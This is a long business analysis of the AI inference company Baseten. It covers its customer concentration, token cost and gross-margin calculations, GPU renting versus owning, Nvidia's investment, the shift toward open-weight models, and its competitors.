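Cursor alone could have accounted for a large share of Baseten's revenue. ABI Research's *SpaceX Signs US$60 Billion Merger Agreement with Cursor* (2026) puts Cursor's ARR at a reported $4 billion in June. If Cursor had been spending just 3 percent of that with Baseten, it would have paid $120 million a year, a fifth of Baseten's estimated $600 million. The 3 percent is hypothetical, and the real share could be much smaller, since ABI also lists CoreWeave, Fireworks and Together AI among Cursor's suppliers. Renbarger and Weber single out Fireworks, not Baseten, as having depended on Cursor.

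### Cursor's change of owner

SpaceX now owns Cursor. The companies signed the agreement on 16 June, six days before Baseten announced its June round, and The Next Web's *SpaceX has closed its $60bn Cursor deal* reports that the purchase took effect on 14 August. Cursor wrote that day that it would have access to "the largest fleet of GPUs in the world". ABI concludes that Baseten and similar providers face a direct risk of losing Cursor's work, because SpaceX has plenty of GPUs in its Colossus data center and Cursor already trains models there.

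No one has reported that Cursor has left Baseten or reduced its spending. Baseten's ARR tripled over a period that includes the first three and a half months of SpaceX's ownership, so if Cursor did move work away, revenue growth from other customers exceeded the loss. The move may also have barely begun, since shifting a product used by so many programmers takes time. ABI Research suggests that inference providers replace lost work by serving smaller AI labs, and notes that Baseten launched a product for them, Frontier Gateway, in May.

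As a second invented example, suppose Baseten bills $150 million a month and one customer accounts for a fifth of it. If that customer leaves, monthly revenue drops to $120 million and ARR falls from $1.8 billion to $1.44 billion. At an unchanged multiple of 16.7, the valuation falls by $6 billion to $24 billion, which is below both prices investors paid in December.

The remaining customers would have to spend 25 percent more to replace the lost revenue. If their spending grew 22 percent a month, that would take about five weeks, and outsiders might never notice the loss. At 3 percent a month, it would take between seven and eight months. Fast growth can therefore hide a dependence on one customer until growth slows, when the loss is hardest to absorb.

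### What audited accounts would show

The investors who put in $3 billion presumably saw Baseten's monthly revenue and a list of its largest customers first, so their decision to invest is some evidence for the valuation. Outsiders will probably have to wait for a stock-market listing to see those figures. Srivastava is working toward one, according to Faisal, but has given no date. In May Srivastava said the cost of securing GPUs was a reason to go public sooner.

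The prospectus would contain audited revenue for past years and, normally, revenue for more recent quarters. These figures would replace the $200 million and $600 million estimates, and anyone could check the earlier growth rates and ARR figures against them. Audited revenue is net of discounts and credits, whereas a company has more freedom in how it calculates ARR.

American accounting rules require a listed company to disclose any customer that provides 10 percent or more of its revenue, though not always by name. If Baseten's accounts reported no such customer, the worst fears about its reliance on a few customers would be wrong. The notes to the accounts normally also give the value of signed contracts for work not yet done. Comparing that value with ARR would show how much of the $1.8 billion, if that figure is accurate, customers have committed to pay.

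Companies that quote net dollar retention in a prospectus usually define it and give it for several periods. For Baseten, the most useful addition would be revenue broken down by the year each customer joined. This would show whether customers from 2024 and 2025 are still increasing their spending, or whether most of the growth came in their first few months. A prospectus also has to describe significant dealings with major shareholders, which would clarify how much Baseten pays Nvidia or earns from companies its investors control.

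## Checking the cost of computing and the profit margin

Baseten rents the GPUs behind nearly everything it sells, so a large part of its revenue goes to cloud providers. The share left after these direct costs is the gross margin, which has to cover research and sales before there is any profit. Baseten has not published its gross margin, but a formula for the cost of producing tokens shows what the margin depends on.

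### The cost of a million tokens

The formula divides the hourly cost of the machines by the number of tokens they actually produce in an hour:

cost per million tokens = hourly cost of the machines ÷ (millions of tokens per hour at full load × share of capacity in use)

Suppose eight GPUs cost $4 an hour each, or $32 an hour in total, and produce 10,000 tokens a second at full load. They would produce 36 million tokens an hour at a cost of about $0.89 per million. If customers use only half the capacity, the GPUs still cost $32 an hour but produce 18 million tokens, so the cost rises to about $1.78 per million. A company charging $1.50 per million would have a gross margin of about 41 percent at full use and would lose money at half use.

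### Applying the formula to GLM-5.3

The programmer's example request to GLM-5.3, one of Baseten's shared models, costs half a cent at list price. That averages $2.00 per million tokens across the 2,000-token prompt and the 500-token answer.

Baseten doesn't publish what it pays for GPUs. It charges customers $9.98 an hour for a B200, so it presumably pays less, and $5 an hour is a reasonable guess. GPU prices probably haven't fallen much this year. In May Srivastava told No Priors that the price of the H100, a chip about four years old, was still going up. *Inference Platform Economics*, a page of course material, reports that Fireworks raised its hourly GPU prices by $1 from 1 May.

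Baseten doesn't publish the total output of a group of GPUs running GLM-5.3 either, but Vercel lists a speed of 78 tokens a second for each user. If eight B200s served 64 users at that speed, they would produce about 5,000 answer tokens a second. Sixty-four users is within the range of 32 to 128 simultaneous requests that Baseten suggests as a starting point for vLLM. Each answer token in the example comes with four prompt tokens, so the total is about 25,000 tokens a second, or 90 million an hour. This estimate is somewhat optimistic because it ignores the wait before each answer begins.

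At $40 an hour for the eight GPUs, a million tokens would cost $0.45 at full load. A shared service can't stay at full load, because demand falls at night and it needs spare capacity for surges. At 60 percent use, the cost is $0.74 and the gross margin at list price is 63 percent. Each of the other rows in the table changes one assumption.

| Assumption changed | Cost per million tokens | Gross margin at $2.00 |
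|---|---|---|
| None ($5 per GPU-hour, 64 users, 60 percent use) | $0.74 | 63 percent |
| GPUs cost $4 an hour | $0.59 | 70 percent |
| GPUs cost $8 an hour | $1.19 | 41 percent |
| 90 percent use | $0.49 | 75 percent |
| 30 percent use | $1.48 | 26 percent |
| 128 users at once | $0.37 | 81 percent |
| 32 users at once | $1.48 | 26 percent |

The row with 128 users is too favorable, since each user's answers would come more slowly in such a large batch. The table also uses the list price for every token. If the GPUs already hold 1,800 of the 2,000 prompt tokens in their cache, Baseten's caching discount cuts the price of the request by 45 percent. The margin would fall from 63 to 32 percent if costs stayed the same, but costs would also fall somewhat because the GPUs have less of the prompt to process.

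The same formula applies to joey-1, Baseten's small decision model, which is priced at a penny per million tokens. At that price, a B200 rented at $5 an hour would have to process about 139,000 tokens a second to cover its cost. A model with 2 billion parameters needs about 4 billion operations per token, so the chip's rated speed allows more than a million tokens a second. Even a penny can therefore cover the cost of computing if there is enough work to keep the chip busy.

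### Which input matters most

In the formula, halving the price of GPUs, doubling their output or doubling the share in use each halves the cost per token. Output per GPU is the most important input because it can change the most in practice.

Activant Capital's *Inference is Accelerating* (2026), a study by an investment firm, reports that vLLM's memory management raises output by two to four times for popular models. SGLang's main innovation, reusing the work done on earlier prompts, raised output by up to 6.4 times on suitable workloads. GPU suppliers are unlikely to offer a comparable discount. But Baseten's rivals can use both programs for free, so competition should force Baseten to pass most of these savings on to customers.

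Only an advantage over rivals can raise the margin for long, and that advantage seems to be small. People in the industry told Activant Capital that custom software performs about 10 percent better than open-source programs on unmodified models. In the GLM-5.3 example, 10 percent more output would raise the margin from 63 to 66 percent. The gap is wider on models that customers have trained further, which are most of what Baseten runs. Baseten may be behind Fireworks and Together AI here, since Activant writes that they optimize kernels, the small programs that run directly on the GPU, and Baseten doesn't.

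Utilization, the share of capacity in use, already looks high. Srivastava said Baseten ran its clusters in the "mid nineties" most of the time, and called that uncomfortable. Raising utilization from 70 to 95 percent cuts the cost per token by 26 percent, but going from 95 to 100 would save only another 5 percent, so Baseten has little left to gain from higher utilization. It also has little spare capacity to handle a surge in demand or a failed cluster. GPUs are scarce enough that the company held a standing meeting at 4 p.m. to match capacity to demand.

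Srivastava didn't define utilization. If it means the share of rented GPUs that Baseten has assigned to customers, a customer's replica that sits idle all night still counts as used. The formula's share in use would then be well below 95 percent.

Providers can fill quiet hours by discounting work that can wait, known as batch inference. According to *Inference Platform Economics*, Fireworks charges about half its normal rate for such work. That price can still be profitable because the company pays for the GPU whether or not it is in use. Srivastava also named batch inference as a way to raise Baseten's utilization.

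### Selling tokens and selling GPU time

Baseten pays for idle time on its shared service, but customers who rent dedicated GPUs pay for the idle hours themselves. At $9.98 an hour for a B200 that costs Baseten $5 an hour, the gross margin is 50 percent even if the customer's model receives no requests.

Baseten pays for every GPU it rents, including those not yet assigned to a customer. The margin on dedicated GPUs is 47 percent if customers are paying for 95 of every 100 B200s, but 28 percent if they are paying for only 70. With 95 of every 100 assigned, a 20 percent discount reduces the margin from 47 to 34 percent.

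The shared service can earn more than dedicated GPUs from the same machines, but with more risk. Eight B200s bring in about $80 an hour as dedicated GPUs at list price. They would bring in about $180 an hour selling GLM-5.3 tokens through the shared service at full load. The shared service therefore earns more only when customers use over 44 percent of its capacity.

Better software also has opposite effects on the two businesses. Sacra's *Fireworks improves unit economics via optimizations* points out that getting more tokens from the same rented GPU raises the gross margin without a price change, which holds for a company that sells tokens. But a customer with dedicated GPUs needs half as many if its model becomes twice as fast, so Baseten's revenue from that customer falls by half unless usage grows. Srivastava argued on the podcast that usage does grow, because developers respond to cheaper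 inference by letting agents run longer. Baseten's figures for the year to June fit this argument, since revenue rose 20-fold even though revenue per unit of volume fell by about half.

About 95 percent of Baseten's tokens are on dedicated deployments, so the difference between what it pays for an hour of GPU time and what its large customers pay probably determines most of its gross margin. (Dedicated deployments' share of revenue could be lower than their share of tokens.) This gives Baseten some protection from falling token prices, as Sacra's *Baseten's lower-cost token model APIs* also suggests, but less from rising GPU rents, unless it can pass the increase on.

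Baseten also sells software that runs on customers' own servers. The customer pays for the GPUs, so the gross margin should be much higher, but Baseten hasn't disclosed how much revenue this brings in.

### Published gross margins

Sacra writes that Baseten "sustains strong gross margins" but gives no number, which makes the statement almost useless for judging the valuation.

The best comparison is Fireworks, which also rents its GPUs and runs open-weight models for many of the same kinds of customers. Sacra's *Fireworks AI* puts the company's gross margin at about 50 percent and reports that the company has told investors it is aiming for 60. Subscription software companies typically have margins above 70 percent. Sacra expects any improvement at Fireworks to come from fuller use of GPUs, newer chips and a shift from shared services to dedicated deployments and post-training. Baseten already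 runs most of its volume on dedicated deployments, so it may have less to gain from that shift.

Nvidia keeps a larger share of its revenue than the companies that rent out its chips. In *The Inference Market Map*, Maheshwari puts Nvidia's gross margin at 74.9 percent in a quarter when it sold $75.2 billion of data-center products.

The table applies different gross margins to the estimate of $1.8 billion in annualized revenue. The last two columns show Baseten's valuation divided by its gross profit, which is revenue multiplied by the gross margin.

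| Gross margin | Annual gross profit | Multiple at $26 billion | Multiple at $30 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 percent | $720 million | 36 | 42 |
| 50 percent | $900 million | 29 | 33 |
| 60 percent | $1.08 billion | 24 | 28 |
| 70 percent | $1.26 billion | 21 | 24 |

Fireworks' July valuation was at most 17.5 times its annualized revenue, or 35 times its gross profit at a 50 percent margin. Baseten's valuation is a slightly lower multiple of revenue, 16.7, but it is a lower multiple of gross profit only if Baseten's margin is above about 48 percent. Baseten hasn't published its margin, and a difference of a few points could reverse the comparison.

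Accounting choices can also change the reported gross margin. Baseten says its researchers and engineers "embed with" customers to train and tune their models. If Baseten counts these employees' pay as a direct cost of serving customers, its gross margin is lower than if it counts the pay as research or sales, so two companies with the same business could report different margins.

### What the new money may buy

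Baseten hasn't published a breakdown of how it will spend the $3 billion. In June it said that round would pay for "compute, software, and talent", which covers almost anything an AI company might spend money on.

Computing is likely to take a large share. Srivastava said in May that anyone who wanted 1,024 B200s from a good cloud provider had to sign for three to five years and pay 20 to 30 percent of the contract's total value in advance. At $5 per GPU-hour, such a contract costs about $45 million a year. The advance payment would range from $27 million (20 percent of a three-year contract) to $67 million (30 percent of a five-year one).

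The same terms would tie up much more cash at Baseten's present size. If its gross margin is 50 percent and nearly all its direct costs are for GPUs, it spends about $900 million a year on them. Doubling its GPU capacity on three-year contracts would require paying $540 million to $810 million in advance, or 18 to 27 percent of the December round. At the average growth rate between the June and December announcements, demand doubles about every three and a half months. A company growing this fast can make a gross profit on every customer and still need to raise money repeatedly.

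Faisal reports that Srivastava plans to buy data-center capacity for Baseten. Srivastava partly confirmed this on the podcast in May, when he listed access to "our own compute" among Baseten's priorities. But buying "capacity" could mean buying servers, leasing space and power for them, or paying for a building, and these differ greatly in cost and risk. No published source gives a site, a size or a date.

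Faisal's account is also the main source for the plan for a stock-market listing. Srivastava's remark in May about going public sooner was only an opinion about timing, and Baseten has announced no filing. A listing would give Baseten another way to raise money for GPUs. It could also borrow, and Srivastava mentioned having recently learned a lot about debt. Loans don't dilute shareholders, but Baseten would have to repay them even if customers left.

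### Renting against owning

An earlier version of Sacra's profile calls Baseten "asset-light" because it owns no GPUs. Renting GPUs lets it add capacity quickly. Srivastava said Baseten could have a new provider in another country running its software within half a day. But he counts only about a dozen good providers, and three or four in the top tier.

A GPU that stays busy usually costs less per hour to own than to rent, because the owner doesn't pay a cloud provider's profit. Suppose a B200, with its share of the server and network, costs $60,000 and lasts five years. That is $12,000 a year. Add $8,000 for power, space and maintenance, and $3,600 for financing at 12 percent on an average balance of half the purchase price. The total is $23,600 a year, or $2.69 an hour, compared with the assumed rent of $5. These figures are invented, but they show that the owner's risk depends on how long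 the chip stays useful. The hourly cost rises to $3.61 if the chip is worth keeping for only three years, and falls to $2.09 if it lasts nine.

Idle time can cancel the saving from owning GPUs. An owned GPU that is busy 54 percent of the time costs as much per useful hour as one rented at $5 an hour that is always busy. A company can avoid most of this idle time by owning enough GPUs for its steady demand and renting more for the peaks.

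Srivastava suggested that the H100 might have a useful life of nine years. Its rising price is evidence that it will stay useful longer than many people expected, but the price partly reflects a shortage. Once supply catches up, customers may prefer newer chips that produce more tokens for the same electricity, and the rent on old ones could fall quickly.

The usual argument for renting chips is that the customer can leave, but contracts of three to five years weaken that argument considerably. A company that signs for five years accepts much of an owner's risk and still pays the provider's profit. It does avoid paying the full purchase price at the start and having to sell old chips at the end.

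Activant Capital expects AI systems to get good enough at writing kernels to make it much easier to move models from Nvidia's chips to other companies' chips, which would weaken Nvidia's pricing power. Cheaper chips would help Baseten if it rents on short contracts, but hurt it if it has just bought a large fleet or signed five-year contracts.

The December round is large enough that Baseten could realistically buy GPUs instead of renting them. At $5 an hour each, $900 million a year would rent the equivalent of about 20,500 B200s. Buying that many at $60,000 each would cost about $1.2 billion, or 41 percent of the new money, before adding any for growth.

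Ownership would also make Baseten's gross margin harder to compare with its earlier figures. When Baseten rents GPUs, the full rent counts as a direct cost, including the part that covers the provider's financing. If Baseten borrowed to buy GPUs, the interest would normally appear below gross profit, so the gross margin would look better. Assuming that the chips last nine years instead of five would raise the margin further, because yearly depreciation on each $60,000 GPU would fall from $12,000 to about $6,700, without saving any cash.

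### Nvidia as investor and chip supplier

Nvidia invested $150 million in Baseten's January round, according to Sacra, and an undisclosed amount in December's. The concern is that some of this money returns to Nvidia, because Baseten pays cloud providers for GPUs that they buy from Nvidia. Nvidia's sales and Baseten's valuation both rise. Because Nvidia profits from the spending as well as the shares, it might accept a higher share price than an investor that doesn't sell chips. Nvidia provided half the money in January, so the concern isn't trivial for that round.

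The best reply is that the documented sums are small compared with the businesses involved. If Baseten spends $900 million a year on GPUs, Nvidia's $150 million would cover two months of that spending, and customers' payments cover far more of it than Nvidia's investment does. At the rate Maheshwari reports, Nvidia sells about $300 billion of data-center products a year. Even if all of Baseten's spending reached Nvidia, it would add only 0.3 percent to those sales, which isn't a good reason to overpay for Baseten's shares. Nvidia didn't lead either round, and December's lead investors don't make chips.

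That reply depends partly on Nvidia's share of the December round. If Nvidia put in another $150 million, it supplied 5 percent of the money, and the price hardly depended on its investment. If Nvidia again supplied half, then $1.5 billion came from a company that profits from Baseten's spending, and the valuation would be much weaker evidence of what independent investors think Baseten is worth.

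Nvidia's role could also affect Baseten's choice of chips, though no published term of the investment requires Baseten to stay with Nvidia. Srivastava said that Baseten was also looking at chips designed for decode but could move fastest with Nvidia's because of their software and supply chain, which is an ordinary commercial reason to stay. Nvidia isn't committed to Baseten alone, since it also owns shares in Fireworks. Sacra notes that Nvidia has bought the inference company Lepton and opened a GPU marketplace that competes with the companies it supplies.

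## Judging whether the growth can last

Baseten can keep growing at close to its recent pace only if companies move much more of their work from closed models to open-weight models that they adapt and control. Its investors expect this shift, which Blackbird calls "inevitable" and argues is driven more by competition than by cost. OpenAI and Anthropic have started to build products that compete with their customers' products, so a startup that pays them for a model is helping to fund a rival. Baseten says open-weight models are now good enough for businesses to treat as serious alternatives. According to Faisal, the company credits this change for the tripling of its revenue since June.

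Both companies profit if people believe them. Traffic and spending data are a better test.

### The share of work going to open-weight models

Much of the data comes from gateways, services that connect a developer to many models through one interface. OpenRouter's *State of AI 2026* (2026) covers 3.1 quadrillion tokens that passed through one of the largest gateways. Open-weight models handled 31 percent of tokens in the first week of December 2025 and 78 percent in the week of 23 November 2026. Their share also rose on Vercel's gateway. Vercel's *DeepSeek overtakes Google on volume, cost per token falls 13.6%* (2026) reports 11 percent in April and 36 percent in July, and heise online's *Vercel-Index* (2026) reports that the share had passed 70 percent by October.

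*Open-Weight AI Models Seize Token Lead* (Vaughan-Nichols, 2026) reports that open-weight models processed 56 percent of Vercel's tokens in August but accounted for only 14 percent of estimated spending. Menlo Ventures' *2026* (2026), a venture firm's report on corporate AI spending, gives much lower shares for both.

| Source and period | Open-weight share of usage | Open-weight share of spending | Average closed price ÷ average open price |
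|---|---|---|---|
| Vercel, July 2026 | 36 percent | 8.6 percent | 6 |
| Vercel, August 2026 | 56 percent | 14 percent | 8 |
| OpenRouter, late November 2026 | 78 percent | just over 25 percent | about 10 |
| Menlo Ventures, 2026 | 19 percent | 4 percent | 6 |

The last column divides each group's share of spending by its share of tokens. In August, open models accounted for 14 percent of spending and 56 percent of tokens, a ratio of 0.25. Closed models accounted for 86 percent of spending and 44 percent of tokens, a ratio of nearly 2, so they cost about eight times as much per token.

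The usage figures differ so widely partly because developers who use a gateway have chosen a tool that makes it easy to change models. A large company with a direct contract with Anthropic may never appear in gateway data. Menlo Ventures looks at businesses more broadly, and although it is an investor in Anthropic, its lower figure fits other evidence. In *Companies kick the tires on open-weight models amid AI cost crunches* (Kulp, 2026), Scott Likens of the consulting firm PwC says that clients often ask about open-weight models but that he doesn't yet see them in use at scale. Constellation Research's *Open-Weight Models Are Gaining Ground in Enterprise AI* (2026) reports that only about one in eight of Vercel's enterprise customers was running an open-weight model in production in June, when such models handled 29 percent of tokens. A fairly small group of heavy users probably accounts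 for much of the growth.

Gateway traffic also excludes most of the business that matters to Baseten. Fireworks, its closest rival, said in November that it was serving more than 40 trillion tokens a day on customers' customized models alone, according to *How big is the open model economy today?* (Lambert, 2026). OpenRouter's total traffic in late November was about 36 trillion tokens a day (250 trillion a week). Lambert calls all the available measurements "incredibly imprecise". The large cloud companies, for example, don't report how much of their business comes from open-weight models.

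### Whether the money is following

Spending on open-weight models is growing quickly from a low base. Total spending on Vercel's gateway rose 74 percent between May and July, while the open-weight share rose from under 4 percent to 8.6 percent, which implies that spending on these models grew at least 3.7-fold in two months. Vercel attributes all of July's increase in the open-weight share to two new Chinese models, Moonshot's Kimi K3 and Z.ai's GLM 5.2, which cost more than eleven times as much per token as DeepSeek's. That is good for companies like Baseten, because customers evidently will pay more for a better open-weight model.

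It also makes Baseten's own growth look less exceptional. A company whose revenue triples between June and December, in a market that may have grown faster than that in a single summer, isn't necessarily winning customers from its rivals. (Vercel values every request at the model maker's list price and counts only four makers, so the comparison is loose.)

Growth shows some signs of slowing. On OpenRouter, paid tokens grew 52-fold between early January and late November, but spending grew only 8.4-fold, and since early October weekly spending hasn't kept pace with usage. OpenRouter suggests customers may have begun to manage their bills more carefully. Baseten announced its tripled revenue in December, so its figures could include at most two months of this trend.

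The size of the market may also limit Baseten's growth. Menlo Ventures estimates that companies' spending on deployed AI had reached $177 billion by September, of which $77.3 billion went on applications. If all of the remaining $100 billion or so were spending on models, the 4 percent open-weight share would be about $4 billion, and Baseten's estimated $1.8 billion would be close to half of it. That seems too high for a company with so many rivals. Menlo Ventures may be leaving out much of what Baseten sells, which is mostly GPU time. But if the $4 billion is even roughly right, Baseten can't grow many times larger by taking customers from Fireworks. The money would have to come from closed models, and so far spending has moved the other way, with the leading laboratories' share of deployment spending rising from 50 to 69 percent in a year.

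### The quality gap

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures the gap between open-weight and closed models in days. Raschka takes an open-weight model's score on an index combining many tests, then finds the first day a publicly available closed model scored as high. On 3 December the best open-weight model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 337. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that level 93 days earlier, and the newer Fable 5.2 scored 368. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, scored 323 and was 177 days behind.

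The lag has stayed within a fairly narrow range. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind at its release in 2024, DeepSeek-R1 was 130 days behind and Kimi K3 was 95. Raschka points out that labs may reach these scores privately before they release anything, so the true lag could be longer.

The gap between open-weight and closed models also varies by task. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) finds open-weight models level or ahead in building website interfaces, but well behind in professional work graded by experts. There, Claude Fable 5 led Kimi K3 by 92 Elo points, which means graders would prefer Fable's work about 63 percent of the time. In a test of finding several facts in a million-token text, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 89 percent and DeepSeek V4 Pro 41 percent. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* reports a longer lag in cybersecurity.

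For Baseten, how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones matters less than whether customers' tasks keep getting harder. Once an open-weight model can sort a bank's complaints well enough, the bank has little reason to pay for a more capable one, so that work moves to the open-weight model and probably stays there. A programmer may give a more capable model bigger jobs, in which case it is worth paying to avoid even a three-month lag. Closed models will steadily lose work if most of it is like the bank's. But if most valuable work is like the programmer's, open-weight models could keep gaining tokens while closed models keep most of the money, which is roughly what happened in 2026.

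### How much cheaper open-weight models are

The averages above overstate the saving for comparable quality, because much of the open-weight traffic runs on very cheap models. *Chinese AI models now capture up to 46% of US enterprise token* (Park, 2026) compares DeepSeek V4 Flash at $0.14 per million input tokens with OpenAI's GPT-5.5 at $5.00. DeepSeek's model is 97 percent cheaper, but the two aren't close substitutes. Park puts Chinese models in general at 60 to 90 percent cheaper.

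The discount on open-weight models shrinks near the top of the quality range. According to Mozilla, at the start of September the best open-weight model was three points behind the leading closed model on one index at 60 percent of its price, and two points behind Claude Fable 5 at 30 percent of its price. A company that wants nearly the best quality might therefore save between 40 and 70 percent, minus the cost of testing, adapting and maintaining the model.

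### Companies that have switched

The legal AI company Harvey shows how strong the financial pressure can be. Constantin (2026) reports in *AI model costs are pushing startups towards cheaper open weights* that Harvey's gross margin fell from about 50 percent to minus 50 percent by June because of what it paid for AI models. Its direct costs therefore rose from about 50 cents to $1.50 per dollar of revenue. The margin turned positive after Harvey built its own model on Kimi K3, so those costs must have fallen by at least a third relative to revenue, though other changes, such as higher prices, could account for some of the improvement.

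Evidence on quality is weaker. The merger-review project that Baseten advertises used Qwen3.5 rather than Kimi K3, and it compared the trained model only with the same model before training. The result doesn't show that Harvey's customers now get work as good as a closed model would produce.

The digital bank Revolut went further and stopped using Claude for coding. Hale (2026) reports in *We were highly skeptical about the cost of AI* that the bank cut its costs by moving to models it hosts itself. This supports only half of the investors' claim. Revolut left a closed model, but a company that hosts its own models may not need Baseten, or may need only its software.

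Larger and older companies are moving more gradually. 机器之心's *OpenAI们被嫌死贵，美国大厂转向开源模型，中国成最大赢家* (2026), a Chinese article that draws on the Financial Times, reports that the telephone company AT&T runs about 40 percent of its AI workloads on open models and aims for 70 percent within a year. The dating company Tinder expected in January to spend $1 million a year on AI. By July it expected to spend $10 million, and it has begun sending some users' requests to open-weight models. Its chief technology officer considers today's leading closed models good enough for about 90 percent of Tinder's tasks. Such tasks are the most likely to move to an open-weight model once one catches up.

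A few well-known corporate customers like AT&T won't sustain Baseten's growth. AT&T processes about 45 billion tokens a day. If 70 percent of them ran on open-weight models at $2.00 per million, the average list price of the example request to GLM-5.3, the bill would be about $23 million a year. At $0.12 per million, the average that AI agents' accounts paid on OpenRouter in November, it would be $1.4 million. Even the higher figure is 1.3 percent of Baseten's estimated annualized revenue.

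### Evidence of switching back

Companies tend to announce savings from open models but not decisions to abandon them, so surveys and traffic data are more useful than news stories. In a survey of developers that Mozilla ran with the research firm SlashData, projects using open models reached production 12 percentage points less often than those using closed models. Developers who had given up on open models differed from those who stayed mainly in the operational problems they named, and differed little on cost and compliance.

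The survey's list of obstacles is encouraging for Baseten. Developers most often named the cost of computing (27 percent), followed by security or compliance (26 percent), maintenance (24 percent), and deployment and scaling (23 percent). Only 17 percent said the models weren't good enough. Apart from compliance, the more common obstacles are largely problems that Baseten charges customers to solve. Half of the developers used both open and closed models, so "switching" usually means moving only some tasks.

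In Vercel's data, a quarter of the teams that ran more than 10 million tokens in both June and July cut their cost per token by more than 30 percent, and another quarter paid at least 20 percent more per token. The teams whose costs rose had typically been paying less than average. Some of them may have tried a cheap model and found it wasn't good enough, or taken on harder work.

### Dependence on Chinese models

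Four of the five shared models in the earlier price table come from Chinese companies, and Baseten has promoted DeepSeek V4 Pro in its website banner. Chinese models are also popular on OpenRouter, where eight of the ten most-used models in August were open-weight and seven of those eight were Chinese, according to Mozilla.

No single maker of open models is indispensable. The venture investor Tunguz describes how DeepSeek lost its early lead to MiniMax and Kimi, before releases from Xiaomi, Alibaba, Tencent and DeepSeek itself changed the order again. A company that serves models from all of these makers can keep serving customers when they switch between them, but it has much less protection against something that affects every Chinese maker at once.

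If the makers stopped publishing weights, the existing models would still work, because nobody can recall files that thousands of companies have copied. New versions might come with stricter licenses. But the existing models would become outdated, since the gap grows by a day for every day without a better release. For Kimi K3.1 Pro, it was 64 days when Moonshot released the weights on 4 November and 93 days on 3 December. After a year with no new open-weight models from anyone, it would be about 15 months.

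The makers have a reason to stop publishing their weights. They sell access to their own models, and customers who run DeepSeek on Baseten don't pay DeepSeek. In August, DeepSeek raised its output prices to between 2.3 and 4.6 times their earlier level, which Mozilla identifies as the first increase in the list price of an open model. A company that wants more revenue may eventually decide that giving away its weights costs it too much. But publishing weights let these makers reach American businesses that would hesitate to send data to a Chinese server, and a maker that withheld the weights of its next model could lose those businesses to one that still published them.

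Government action is a less predictable risk. The US government debated a ban on Chinese models over the summer and declined to impose one, according to Mozilla. A later government could, for example, bar federal contractors from using Chinese models or bar American companies from hosting them. Baseten would lose some customers under a rule for contractors. A ban on hosting would remove most of its best shared models and force customers with adapted Chinese models to train replacements.

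Even a short interruption can be damaging. American export controls took Claude Fable 5 off the market for three weeks in June. When it returned to Vercel's gateway, daily volume recovered almost exactly to its previous level, but nine in ten of the teams that used it in July had never used it before. Choosing an American closed model doesn't remove political risk, because export controls can interrupt access to those models too.

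Customers can impose their own restrictions on Chinese models. A Chinese model on an American server doesn't send data to its maker, so Baseten can answer that common worry. Hidden flaws are harder to rule out when nobody outside the company that made the model has seen its training data. Switching to American models doesn't solve this problem, because none of the sixteen notable open releases that Mozilla examined came with its full data recipe.

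The fallback for customers who use Chinese models improved on 1 December, just before Baseten's announcement, when Amazon published the weights of Ergo. By Raschka's measure, Ergo is 84 days behind Kimi K3.1 Pro, so a customer who had to give up Chinese models would lose about three months of progress. The customer would keep its data and scoring rules and could use them to train an adapted version of Ergo, perhaps with Baseten's help. Switching would be expensive for many customers but probably wouldn't put Baseten out of business. The greater danger is that some customers would go back to Anthropic or OpenAI instead.

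### Competing inference companies

Baseten's closest competitors are Fireworks and Together AI. According to Sacra's *Baseten expands into model lifecycle management*, Together AI already sold training and inference through one interface, and Baseten's move into both is partly an attempt to keep the money its customers already spend. Modal lets programmers run almost any code on rented GPUs, Fal specializes in models that generate images and video, and Gimlet Labs is the smaller company that raised money in three tranches.

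| Company | Date | Amount raised | Valuation | Valuation ÷ annualized revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseten | December 2026 | $3 billion | $26 billion and $30 billion | about 14 and 17 (estimated) |
| Fireworks | July 2026 | $1.5 billion | $17.5 billion | at most 17.5 |
| Gimlet Labs | 2026 | $300 million | about $3 billion | – |
| Fal | December 2025 | $140 million | $4.5 billion | – |
| Modal | September 2025 | $87 million | $1.1 billion | – |
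| Together AI | February 2025 | $305 million | $3.3 billion | – |

The 2025 valuations are too old to show what those companies are worth now, but they show how investors ranked Baseten at the time. In February 2025, Together AI's valuation was four times Baseten's $825 million. By September, Baseten was worth about twice as much as Modal, and the following winter it was only slightly ahead of Fal. Investors' opinion of who leads this market has changed in less than two years and could change again.

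Fireworks is the most useful comparison because its round is recent and its business is very similar. In July, Fireworks was valued at $17.5 billion and Baseten at $13 billion. It is hard to tell which is larger today, since Fireworks reports tokens and Baseten reports calls. Baseten handled a billion calls a day in June. That would be 3.5 trillion tokens a day if the calls were as long as the average human user's request on OpenRouter, or 86 trillion if they were as long as the average agent's. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) cites a daily volume of more than 40 trillion tokens from Fireworks' July funding announcement, which is in the middle of that range.

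### Clouds, laboratories and customers' own servers

The large cloud companies can sell the same models and have advantages that no startup can match. Amazon Bedrock and Microsoft's Azure offer open-weight models, and Databricks, which many large businesses use to store and analyze data, hosts GLM, Kimi, DeepSeek and Qwen. A customer that has committed to spending a certain amount with one of these companies can run a model there without signing a new contract. The cloud companies also own the GPUs that Baseten rents, so they can charge less than Baseten and still make a profit. Amazon now has its own open-weight model too. Baseten argues that no cloud company has much reason to help customers spread work across several clouds.

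Closed laboratories receive most of the money spent on models. In July, Anthropic received 65 percent of spending on Vercel's gateway while handling 30 percent of the tokens. Its cheapest model cost about two-thirds of the gateway's average price, so customers who wanted something much cheaper had to use another provider. OpenAI met demand for cheaper models with GPT-5-Nano, a small model priced at a sixth of the average. GPT-5-Nano accounted for 85 percent of the volume that OpenAI added in July, which shows that a closed laboratory can compete for simple, repetitive work when it chooses to. DeepSeek V4 Flash was cheaper still, at a sixteenth of the average.

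A price cut by the laboratories would hurt Baseten, and better inference software couldn't easily make up for it. Suppose a company saves 60 percent by running an open-weight model. If the price of the closed model fell by half, the saving would shrink to 20 percent, and many companies wouldn't think that worth the work of training and testing. Such a cut would also reduce the laboratories' revenue from customers who would have stayed anyway, which is probably why Anthropic hadn't made one by July.

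Customers who run their own servers are the smallest group of competitors today, but they include the kind of company whose loss would hurt Baseten most. Revolut's decision is one example, and SpaceX's purchase of Cursor may be another.

### Whether inference is a commodity

In a commodity business, customers can't tell one supplier's product from another's, so they buy from the cheapest and nobody earns much profit. Sceptics argue that inference is becoming a commodity business. Many companies sell the same models, the best software for running them is free, and prices keep falling.

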